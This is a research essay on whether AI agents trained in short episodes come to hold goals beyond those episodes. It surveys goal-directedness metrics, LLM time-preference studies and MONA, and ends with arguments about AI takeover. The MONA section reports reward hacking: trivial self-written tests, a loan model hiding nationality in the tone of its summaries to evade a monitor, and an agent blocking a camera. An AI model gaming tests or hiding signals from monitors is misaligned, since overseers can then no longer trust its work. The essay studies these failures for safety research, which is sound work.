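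This definition identifies reasons but doesn't separate ends from means, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in the agent's model of the world, its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something it values. The planner who cares only about the fee therefore doesn't intend the town to have water in ten years, because nothing that happens then can affect the fee.

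The table applies this test and three others to the three cases.

| Test | Wants the outcome for itself | Uses it as a means to reward | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the distant outcome | Stops working for it | Stops if the work no longer brings reward | Carries on |
| Announce an earlier cutoff | Still prepares for what comes after | Drops preparation that no longer pays | Carries on, unless it has learned to react to the time left |
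| Offer more reward now at the expense of the later outcome | Turns down some offers | Takes the reward | Follows the more familiar cue |
| Name a different goal in the prompt | Keeps some of its old aim | Follows the new goal if that pays | Follows if training included similar prompts |

Announcing a cutoff can show that nothing after it matters to the agent, as the time-aware hopper's "photo finish" dive suggests. But that hopper had trained on many episodes in which the clock ran out, so the dive could be a habit triggered by the clock. A better test would use a cutoff that never occurred in training. The cutoff also has to be in units that the agent uses. Carlsmith points out that a model may learn a budget of simulated steps, tokens or clicks, none of which corresponds neatly to calendar time.

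Offering the agent a trade tests the sacrifice condition directly. The later outcome should be one that training never attached a stored value to, so that the agent has to work out its value and the test avoids the corridor agent's false positive. A refusal shows only that the agent would have had to give up too much, or that it recognized the test and had a reason to hide its goal.

Changing the prompt shows how much of a plan comes from the instructions. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first. Both the goal and the intermediate step came from the prompt. A plan that follows the prompt this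 closely is poor evidence that the model has a goal that persists across prompts, though the model could still have such a goal and serve it by following instructions.

Changing the prompt may also change more than the outcome being tested. GPT-4 translated a French text on making explosives, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make them. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More plausibly, the extra sentence made the danger easier to recognize. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent responds optimally to every change in its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. GPT-4 meets these conditions only approximately at best, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the test is right about GPT-4.

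Researchers can also alter an agent's internal signals. In the Sokoban experiments, they wrote a new route into the network and the agent followed it, which showed that the plan caused the behaviour. To test for a far-reaching goal in a similar way, researchers would need to find a signal for a particular later outcome, then show that weakening it makes the agent take more reward now without making it less capable. A signal that raises the value of all later outcomes would show how patient the agent is, but not which outcome it is pursuing.

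### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to put a number on how goal-directed a system is. Everitt and colleagues separate goal-directedness from ability by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of its ability would give 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimate the full-ability score by testing each part of the task separately.

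Eight models, all now old, were tested in the spring of 2025. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. No model was perfect on a task that required planning and then building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were highly goal-directed because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

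This measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score can therefore reflect a competing goal rather than a weak one. The measure shows that a model can be competent without being equally goal-directed, but it does not show how far ahead any goal reaches.

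MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. They assume that the system pursues a certain goal with some level of skill and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. They then choose the level of skill that fits best:

score = average log-probability of the system's actions under this assumption − average log-probability under random guessing

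For example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, so the score is the difference, 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The method can also search over many possible goals for the one that best predicts behaviour.

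One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's outcome. MacDermott and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion that researchers don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of goal-directedness. But the result also makes it harder to tell how far ahead an agent's goal extends. An agent's actions during an episode affect later events only through the state at the cutoff, so an agent with a goal beyond the cutoff will also look strongly directed at that state. A high score for the state at the cutoff therefore doesn't show whether the agent's goal ends there or extends further.

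The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions. The score describes behaviour only in the situations that occurred, so the first CoinRun agent would appear strongly directed towards reaching the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

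Looking inside the system can help with both problems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, moving through small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

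Based on behaviour alone, the detours could come from a habit of collecting keys, a second goal or a mistake about the task. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Its activity contained more information about later steps before it reasoned in writing, and shifted towards the next move afterwards. The map makes it less likely that the model was only reacting to cues, but both the map and the plans cover only a single grid.

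A more basic objection is that there may be no fact to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), an earlier measure that compares how well the descriptions "agent" and "device" fit a system is explicitly based on a similar view, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On that view, whether a system has goals has no answer independent of the observer. But an agent would still behave differently in each of the three cases when someone moves a cutoff or offers a trade, so even someone who thinks that "goal" is only a useful description needs to know which description will still work outside training.

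### Choosing between sooner and later

In several studies, language models choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. This choice resembles the trade in the table, and a model that reliably preferred the later reward might seem to have far-reaching goals.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Each model reported the first question at which it would switch to waiting, and the researchers converted the answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

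They then told the models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". A model that followed both instructions fully would show a difference of 0.33 between the two discount factors. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

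For the two models that responded well, a single sentence in the prompt largely determined how patient they were. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. This shows that they interpreted the roles correctly, but it doesn't reveal a preference that persists across roles. When asked to explain its choice, a DeepSeek model answered that it had no use for money and had relied on how people commonly decide. Such explanations aren't reliable, but the model may have been predicting a typical human answer.

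Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for time preference in both the behaviour and the internals of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. Several methods all pointed to roughly the upper half of the network. The researchers then added a vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the activity in one layer. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The model's free-form answers also moved from dealing with urgent problems towards broader strategy. Adding the vector more strongly reduced the quality of the text.

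The model therefore has an internal signal that affects whether it favours earlier or later options. But the vector shifted answers towards the long term in general, not towards a particular outcome. It works like a setting for patience, and a patient agent may have no long-term goal of its own.

The behavioural tests raise doubts about whether the models had a stable preference. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, Qwen3 models appeared several times more patient than people. The usual formula values a delayed reward at its amount divided by 1 + k × days. In the human comparison group, k was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 today, while the models' k was below 0.005, which makes it worth at least $67. But when the researchers raised the later reward to find where the answer would change, Qwen3-4B, reasoning in writing, chose $31 today over $620 in a week.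 In another trial, it wrote that it preferred $14 today and then answered "later".

In a larger test, 30 models each answered 960 investment questions. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some questions said the money was needed in one to five years, so only the six-month option could pay in time. On those questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on the order of the options. When the researchers swapped them, it chose the same investment in at most 6% of cases.

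The strongest models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose an option that could pay by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. But because the larger sum arrives after ten years, careful reasoning would lead to the same choices, so one can't tell from the answers which process produced them.

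With no deadline, the order of the options still affected some capable models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more consistent, choosing it 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which steered models towards emotions such as sadness, also found large differences between model families in how consistently their choices followed the terms of the offer.

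Even a preference as consistent as Opus 4.7's is weak evidence of a standing goal. Someone who took $20,000 after six months would need a return of about 18% a year to have $100,000 at the ten-year mark, so a model that only gives sound financial advice would recommend waiting. The model also receives no money and gives up nothing by choosing the later payment. Although the question mentions ten years, the model answers it within one episode, and any reward in training would depend on how good the answer seems at that point. In a stronger experiment, the later option would lead to an outcome after the episode that no instruction asks for, and choosing it would lower the model's score on the task at hand. The experiment would then check whether the model still chooses that option across different prompts and orderings of the options.

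## Whether a forecast of later outcomes counts as a reward for them

The corridor agent passes up a nearby reward of 2 for a distant reward of 10 because training credits its last move before the cutoff with a forecast of later rewards. If that forecast counts as a reward for the later outcome, short episodes can train an agent directly towards distant outcomes. Otherwise, training has rewarded the agent only for a prediction of those outcomes, which may be wrong.

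### The span that training responds to

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. Its length depends on which consequences can affect the gradients. If training runs from January to the end of June, no update can depend on anything that happens later, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months and may be much shorter.

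The two kinds of episode can differ in length. Carlsmith warns against calling the prediction of a single token an episode and concluding that training never pushes a language model to look further ahead. Later positions in a transformer use the network's activity at earlier ones, so training also adjusts that earlier activity to help predict later tokens.

The incentivized episode limits only what training can directly reward or punish, so a model may still come to care about things outside it. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people care about effects that distant.

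Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode excludes outcomes that are only forecast. A consequence lies within the episode only if it happens first and the gradients then respond to it. Suppose a model acts, a human predicts how many gold coins the action will bring, and training applies the gradient before any coins arrive. The coins would fall outside the episode even if the predictions were perfect and the gradients were therefore the same as if training had waited for the coins. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are one way short incentivized episodes might produce agents that optimize over long periods.

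### A forecast in place of an outcome

Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 1, moves right twice and reaches the cutoff in cell 3. The software then resets the corridor, so the two moves have no later consequences that could affect the gradient. Training adds an estimated value for cell 3, but that estimate comes from other episodes. By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode is at most two moves long.

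But an agent that cared only about those two moves would take the 2, and training discourages that. In this sense, training does punish the agent for ignoring what lies beyond the cutoff. Carlsmith discusses a similar tension in cases where a longer-term goal earns more reward than a shorter-term one. He grants that it is natural to say training then pressures the model towards the longer-term goal, but he still calls that goal "beyond-episode" because later events don't affect the gradients.

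One could argue instead that the incentivized episode is longer than two moves, because later episodes correct the forecast. If someone removed the 10, agents that started in cell 5 would no longer receive it. The estimates for cells 5, 4 and 3 would fall one after another, and eventually an agent in cell 1 would go left. Training therefore responds to what happens in cell 6, but with a delay and through other episodes.

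This argument works for outcomes that other episodes contain, but it fails for effects that only the agent's own action could have produced. Suppose cell 1 has a visible switch. Flipping it takes one move and raises the reward in cell 6 to 20, but every reset turns it off. No two-move episode can include both the flip and the reward, and no episode starts with the switch on. The agent therefore never receives the 20, and a table of values has nothing to pass back to the flip. The forecast reflects what usually follows from a cell, which leaves out what flipping the switch would have changed.

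The result is different if the environment keeps running. Suppose the cutoff only divides the record into two-move pieces, and the agent continues from the same cell with the switch still on. Three consecutive episodes then cover everything from the flip to the 20. Bootstrapping passes the 20 back, so flipping the switch becomes worth about 11.8, while walking right without flipping it is worth about 6.6. The consequences of the flip happen before the later updates to its value and affect them. If the learner stores and reuses transitions, it also updates the recorded flip again to reflect what followed. So even by Carlsmith's strict test, the incentivized episode extends well past the cutoff, and only the length of training limits it.

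### Later rewards without a forecast

When an environment keeps running, later rewards can shape behaviour even if the updates contain no forecast of them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in each round.

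| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent's objective treats each round as a separate episode. An agent that maximizes this objective should defect, but with any discount factor above 0.5 it should cooperate.

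They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. With REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable according to the reward they earned, the incentive to cooperate almost always stayed hidden, and the agents defected. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that has just cooperated starts the next round in a better position, but still earns more in that round by defecting. The update therefore reinforces defecting and doesn't reinforce the earlier cooperation that led to the better position.

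Adding an outer loop of selection changed the result. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the software replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. This may be because selection tends to remove learners that keep defecting. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once, which may get it copied, but if it keeps defecting, it then earns −0.5 per round while the cooperators earn 0.

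Selection produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, so a longer time span can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to start from a better position. To isolate the effect of the time span, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the most recent rounds. This produced cooperation only when the total covered more than one round.

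Experiments with Q-learning showed that the correlation can be enough without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time after the researchers gave it one artificial memory of defecting for −0.5 and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without such a set-up, it always learned to defect.

In this version of Q-learning, a move's estimated value is the average reward it has earned so far. The agent usually repeats the move with the higher estimate, so most cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0, while most defections follow another defection and earn −0.5. When the estimate for defecting is higher, a run of defections lowers it again. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. The pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds.

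Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. Like a reset, the swap breaks the link between a learner's action and its own next situation. Swapping kept Q-learners from cooperating most of the time. It also reduced cooperation under population-based training to near the level without selection, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

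In a simulated news service, each recommendation increased users' interest in the article's topic and affected how likely they were to return. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Context swapping didn't help here. The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase them.

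These results show that training can favour giving up reward now for reward in a later episode, but not that the agents have far-reaching goals. In the tests with REINFORCE, the whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The agent can't represent the next round, so the later outcome can't be its reason for making the sacrifice. The same question arises in *non myopia stories*, a forum post that imagines 100 AI stamp collectors. Gradient descent updates them every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the best 50 over the worst 50. The post concludes that this selects for models that maximize stamps over all days. A commenter objects that it selects for behaviours that brought in stamps before, and that a model can have these without comparing expected results. A reply argues that selection would weed out agents that only look backwards, which is plausible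 when circumstances change too quickly for old habits to work.

Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. Researchers who try many training methods and keep the best are also running an outer loop, but he considers this loop too weak to matter much.

### Judges who look ahead

GRPO doesn't use a value function, but forecasts can still enter a language model's training when the person or other model judging an answer scores it on its likely consequences.

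Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximize the company's profit over the next year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the company could instead reward actions that seem likely to increase profit. The model might then learn to aim at profit or at the company's assessments of its actions. If the assessments are good and hard to manipulate, aiming directly at profit may score at least as well, because the model doesn't waste effort thinking about its supervisor.

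With such a judge, how far ahead a model is rewarded for planning depends on the judge's forecasts, not the length of the episode. Those forecasts contain less information than the outcomes would. A judge may foresee that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account. A judge that can't foresee the harm gives the same score to a model that wants profit without the harm and a model that doesn't care about the harm, so its scores can't favour the better goal. Carlsmith concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, even if the training episodes are short.

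A different approach is to use the judge's foresight to limit what the agent learns to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. For each action, the agent maximizes:

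immediate reward + approval

The approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the agent gets no credit for preparing a trick that increases its reward several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in an idealized diagram of the two kinds of training, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the immediate result, its reward, and the approval. It still has an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step.

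Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later return expected under the best possible policy, an agent that maximizes one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task, because the sum of immediate reward and approval is the true value of the action. If the approval is based on an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards.

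This result also supports the criticism that an agent might learn to reason far ahead even though the approach optimizes only one step in training, because to predict perfect approval in unfamiliar situations it would have to work out the long-term effects of its actions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in 2020 Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted optimization and warned that a model might learn to optimize within its own context. They claim only that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, not that the agent will never carry one out.

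The case for approval therefore depends on which mistakes each kind of training reinforces. An ordinary reward can reinforce a strategy that nobody understands if the measured outcome is good. Approval-based training rewards a step only if it looks useful to the judge. This protects against plans with steps that look bad or pointless, but less against plans whose steps all look good because the judge is wrong about where they lead.

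### What MONA prevents and what it costs

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. In the first two environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model.

In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. A judge scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. In one case, the tests checked only that an empty list gives an empty list, and the code always returned an empty list.

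In the second, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. A correct decision earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances indicate the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. A model that doesn't use nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

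The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent has up to 50 steps and earns 1 for each box it pushes in, minus 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in. The approval comes from the values of a policy that does the task as intended.

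| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code, 2 steps | Higher measured reward, worse code on separate tests | Lower measured reward, better code on separate tests |
| Loan decisions, 2 steps | Reward above 0.4, by using nationality | Reward of about 0.4 |
| Camera Dropbox, up to 50 steps | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan task, the agent given ordinary training learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

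The researchers also varied how many steps training optimized over in Camera Dropbox. Longer spans made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task well, but it could still succeed without blocking the camera. In another test, they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

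A shorter span isn't always closer to the ideal. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and receives a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and receives −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again.

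An agent trained with MONA misses any reward that depends on plans whose value the judge can't see in advance. The researchers' example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A human judge probably wouldn't have approved of it, so an agent would have had difficulty learning it through MONA. Losing reward was desirable in the loan task, where the lost reward came entirely from using nationality, but in Go it would have made the agent less skilled. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answer to each test.

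The benefit can also disappear if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and the researchers used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to it. A better forecaster could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that traders in a prediction market who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the approval would then encourage the trick.

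The MONA paper describes a range of ways to construct approval, with a trade-off between safety and measured reward. At the safe end, the judge considers how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so. At the other end, the judge lets the agent finish in the real environment and bases approval on the actual reward, which is the same as ordinary training. In the main language-model experiments, the judge estimated how useful an action would be without seeing what the agent did next. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces and extends the grid world, and describes the effect of outcome-dependent approval on MONA's safety as a critical open question.

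### Following the forecaster's mistakes

Temporal-difference learning and far-sighted approval can give an agent the same number for a move. In the corridor, a judge who knew the way could score each move by the discounted value of the next cell, and the agent in cell 1 would go right. The two methods differ in how they respond to a wrong forecast.

If someone removes the 10, a temporal-difference learner's estimates gradually fall, but a judge who hasn't heard about the change keeps approving of every step to the right. MONA keeps outcomes out of the approval by design, so training doesn't correct the judge. An agent that knew the 10 was gone and cared about collecting it would turn left and score 2, while an agent that followed the judge's mistaken approval would score about 6.6.

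Training on a forecast therefore rewards actions that the forecaster expects to turn out well, even when the forecaster is wrong. When the forecast is right, an agent that wants the later outcome and an agent that wants approval may act the same way, in which case training can't select between them. But if an agent can tell that the forecast is wrong, training favours wanting approval over wanting the outcome.

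## The argument from long-range planning to long-range goals

Even if training never rewards an agent for wanting a distant outcome, the agent might come to want one anyway. One argument says that we should expect this of any agent that plans far enough ahead. Several authors have supplied parts of it, and the parts fit together as follows:

1. Training in short episodes can produce agents that plan far beyond those episodes.
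2. An agent that plans that far needs a target to steer by.
3. A target has no time limit unless training adds one.
4. Training doesn't remove a target that costs no reward inside the episode.

Therefore, an agent that learns to plan far ahead will come to hold far-reaching goals, even if all its training episodes were short.

"Target" can mean two things in this argument. An agent following a long plan needs a target that lasts as long as the plan does. A far-reaching goal must also lead the agent to give up reward inside an episode. The premises can all be true of the weaker kind of target without establishing the conclusion, which is about the stronger kind.

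### Planning past the episode

Training on short episodes can clearly produce far-reaching competence, but the evidence that it produces long-range planning, which the premise requires, is weaker. The corridor agent and the cube-pushing robot reached rewards beyond their episodes by using stored values, without planning. The Sokoban network did plan, but only to the end of its level. Language models come closest to fitting the premise, since they write plans for months or years when asked, and the leading models also carry out long software tasks.

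Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that an AI could learn practical long-term planning from training on short time scales. His evidence was that language models are trained to predict the next word and still have a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over long periods. He expected that understanding to keep improving without longer training episodes. Time horizons have grown since then, as he would have predicted, but longer episodes may explain part of the growth.

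The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, question how useful long-range planning is. They argue that companies and countries are chaotic systems, which nobody can predict beyond a certain point, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in setting long-term strategy. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored lower than future doctors (0.85 versus 1.2 standard deviations above average), although the executives earned three times as much.

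Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He replied that good executives are still unusually smart, that they also depend on experience and on abilities such tests capture poorly, and that companies don't choose executives perfectly. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI that plans over years can exist. Their argument is mainly a reason to expect less demand for such systems, and it doesn't refute the premise that training can produce them.

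### Whether a long plan needs a target

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the ability to do long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting are more or less the same thing. He means "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it reaches it however its opponent plays.

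His reason is that long real-world tasks are full of surprises. Suppose each step of a plan has a 1% chance of going wrong in an unforeseen way. An agent that follows a fixed script will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To do better, it has to notice the problem and find another way to the same outcome. If it pursued a different outcome after every obstacle, it would rarely achieve any that it set out to achieve.

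Soares says the point seems almost tautological, and he defines wanting as something very close to far-reaching competence. If the two are the same, the premise is true by definition, but we can't learn anything from it about goals in a stronger sense. His argument does add something when it turns to obstacles the agent has never met. A habit can handle familiar obstacles, as when the hopping robot recovers from an awkward landing, but an agent that gets around an unfamiliar one has probably chosen its action because of where it leads. That is good evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on the outcome, though it doesn't show that the agent would sacrifice anything for that outcome.

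An agent can steer towards a distant outcome without having a goal of its own beyond the task. A language model, for example, can get its target from the prompt. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on arguments that AI will seize power, helps to separate steering towards an outcome from having such a goal. It begins with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If someone moves the lever so that it is six steps away, we expect the rat to walk six steps, not to stop after three. Describing the rat as trying to reach the lever predicts its behaviour better than a list of movements does.

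The essay takes two properties from this example. A system is internally coherent if its parts all work towards some outcome in a given setting, and behaviourally flexible if it can get around obstacles to that outcome. The essay argues that language-model agents will probably have both, because developers train them to help with whatever the prompt asks and to cope with problems such as code that won't run. But according to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, arguments for takeover also assume that training gives the model preferences about outcomes that don't depend on the context and that extend beyond the episode, and that the model plans to satisfy those preferences.

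Soares could reply that a prompt to build a profitable company leaves thousands of decisions open, and that the agent has to keep aiming at the same thing while it makes them. He also argues that the target an agent ends up with need not be the one it was trained on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good food and the admiration of friends, and then invented birth control. This is a fair warning about which target an agent will have, but it doesn't show that the target has to outlast the task. An agent could work on a company for five years because of a prompt, recover from every setback, and have no goal left once the prompt was withdrawn.

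A further objection is that agents can perform well without aiming at anything. The corridor agent walks right, though it has no record of the reward that taught it to. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has a well-known slogan for this idea, that reward is not the optimization target. In methods that adjust a policy directly, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The agent doesn't have to know that reward exists, let alone want it.

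Critics answered that the slogan fails for systems that search. One pointed to AlphaZero, which looks ahead in the game and scores finished games by whether it won. The critic argued that AlphaZero therefore optimizes for winning, regardless of how its networks were trained. Turner agreed that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search over an explicit reward, but he denied that AlphaZero as a whole is such a system.

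MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, helps explain how both could have a point. In Atari, its search relies mostly on learned value estimates, which can be wrong. If the estimate for a certain position is too high, the agent will try to reach that position. So the search has a target, as the critics say, but the target may differ from the reward, as Turner says.

Either answer supports the premise for agents that really search. Neither shows that such an agent's goals extend past the end of its episode, because AlphaZero's target, whether a win or an estimate of one, doesn't extend past the end of the game. The premise doesn't apply to agents that rely on habit, yet some of the clearest demonstrations of reach beyond the episode come from agents with stored values and no search.

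### Whether targets come with a time limit

Suppose an AI collects stamps, and at the end of each day training rewards it for the stamps it collected that day. It might learn to want as many stamps as possible today, or just as many stamps as possible. The second goal seems simpler, because it leaves out the time limit.

Carlsmith presents the argument that most goals have no time limit by default, and others have made similar points. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* traces one version to Evan Hubinger, who argues that turning a model's rough aims into long-term goals is a short and simple change for training to make. Mark Xu adds that caring about something only in certain situations is more complicated to specify than caring about it in general. These claims rest on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that hold across their training examples, which is partly why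 they can handle new ones.

Suppose adding a time limit to a goal takes ten extra yes-or-no choices to specify, and each choice halves the chance that training starts out with the limited goal. The unlimited goal is then 1,024 times as likely at the start. But if each update shifted the odds by just 1% in favour of the limited goal, about 700 updates would cancel that advantage. The starting odds therefore matter only if the two goals seldom lead to different rewards during training.

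Nobody knows how many choices a time limit takes, because a goal that is simple in English may not be simple in a network. Whether a goal is simple also depends on what the network would otherwise have learned. Some people who expect long-term goals call "be obedient" a simple goal because it replaces a long list of separate ones, such as writing a poem when the user asks for one. Ngo uses obedience as an example of a constraint, which he thinks is harder to specify than a desirable outcome. These views are compatible, because obedience can be simpler than a long list of goals and more complicated than an outcome.

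The network may also already represent time, as the time-aware agents that Pardo and colleagues trained do. A time limit then adds little, because it can use a signal the agent needs anyway. Agents that learn values with a discount factor have a softer limit built into every estimate, so for them a target without a time limit is not the default that training has to correct. That premise fits language models trained with GRPO better, because they have no discount and don't necessarily have a clock.

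Many targets also need no time limit because they can be completed, such as fixing a bug, proving a theorem or winning a game. Stamps are unusual in that one can always want more of them. As a defender of the premise could point out, even "solve this problem" has an unlimited reading, since the model might care whether the problem ever gets solved, like Carlsmith's model that would write to future mathematicians about it. But such a goal reaches past the episode only if the agent fails to solve the problem within it, and more capable agents will fail less often.

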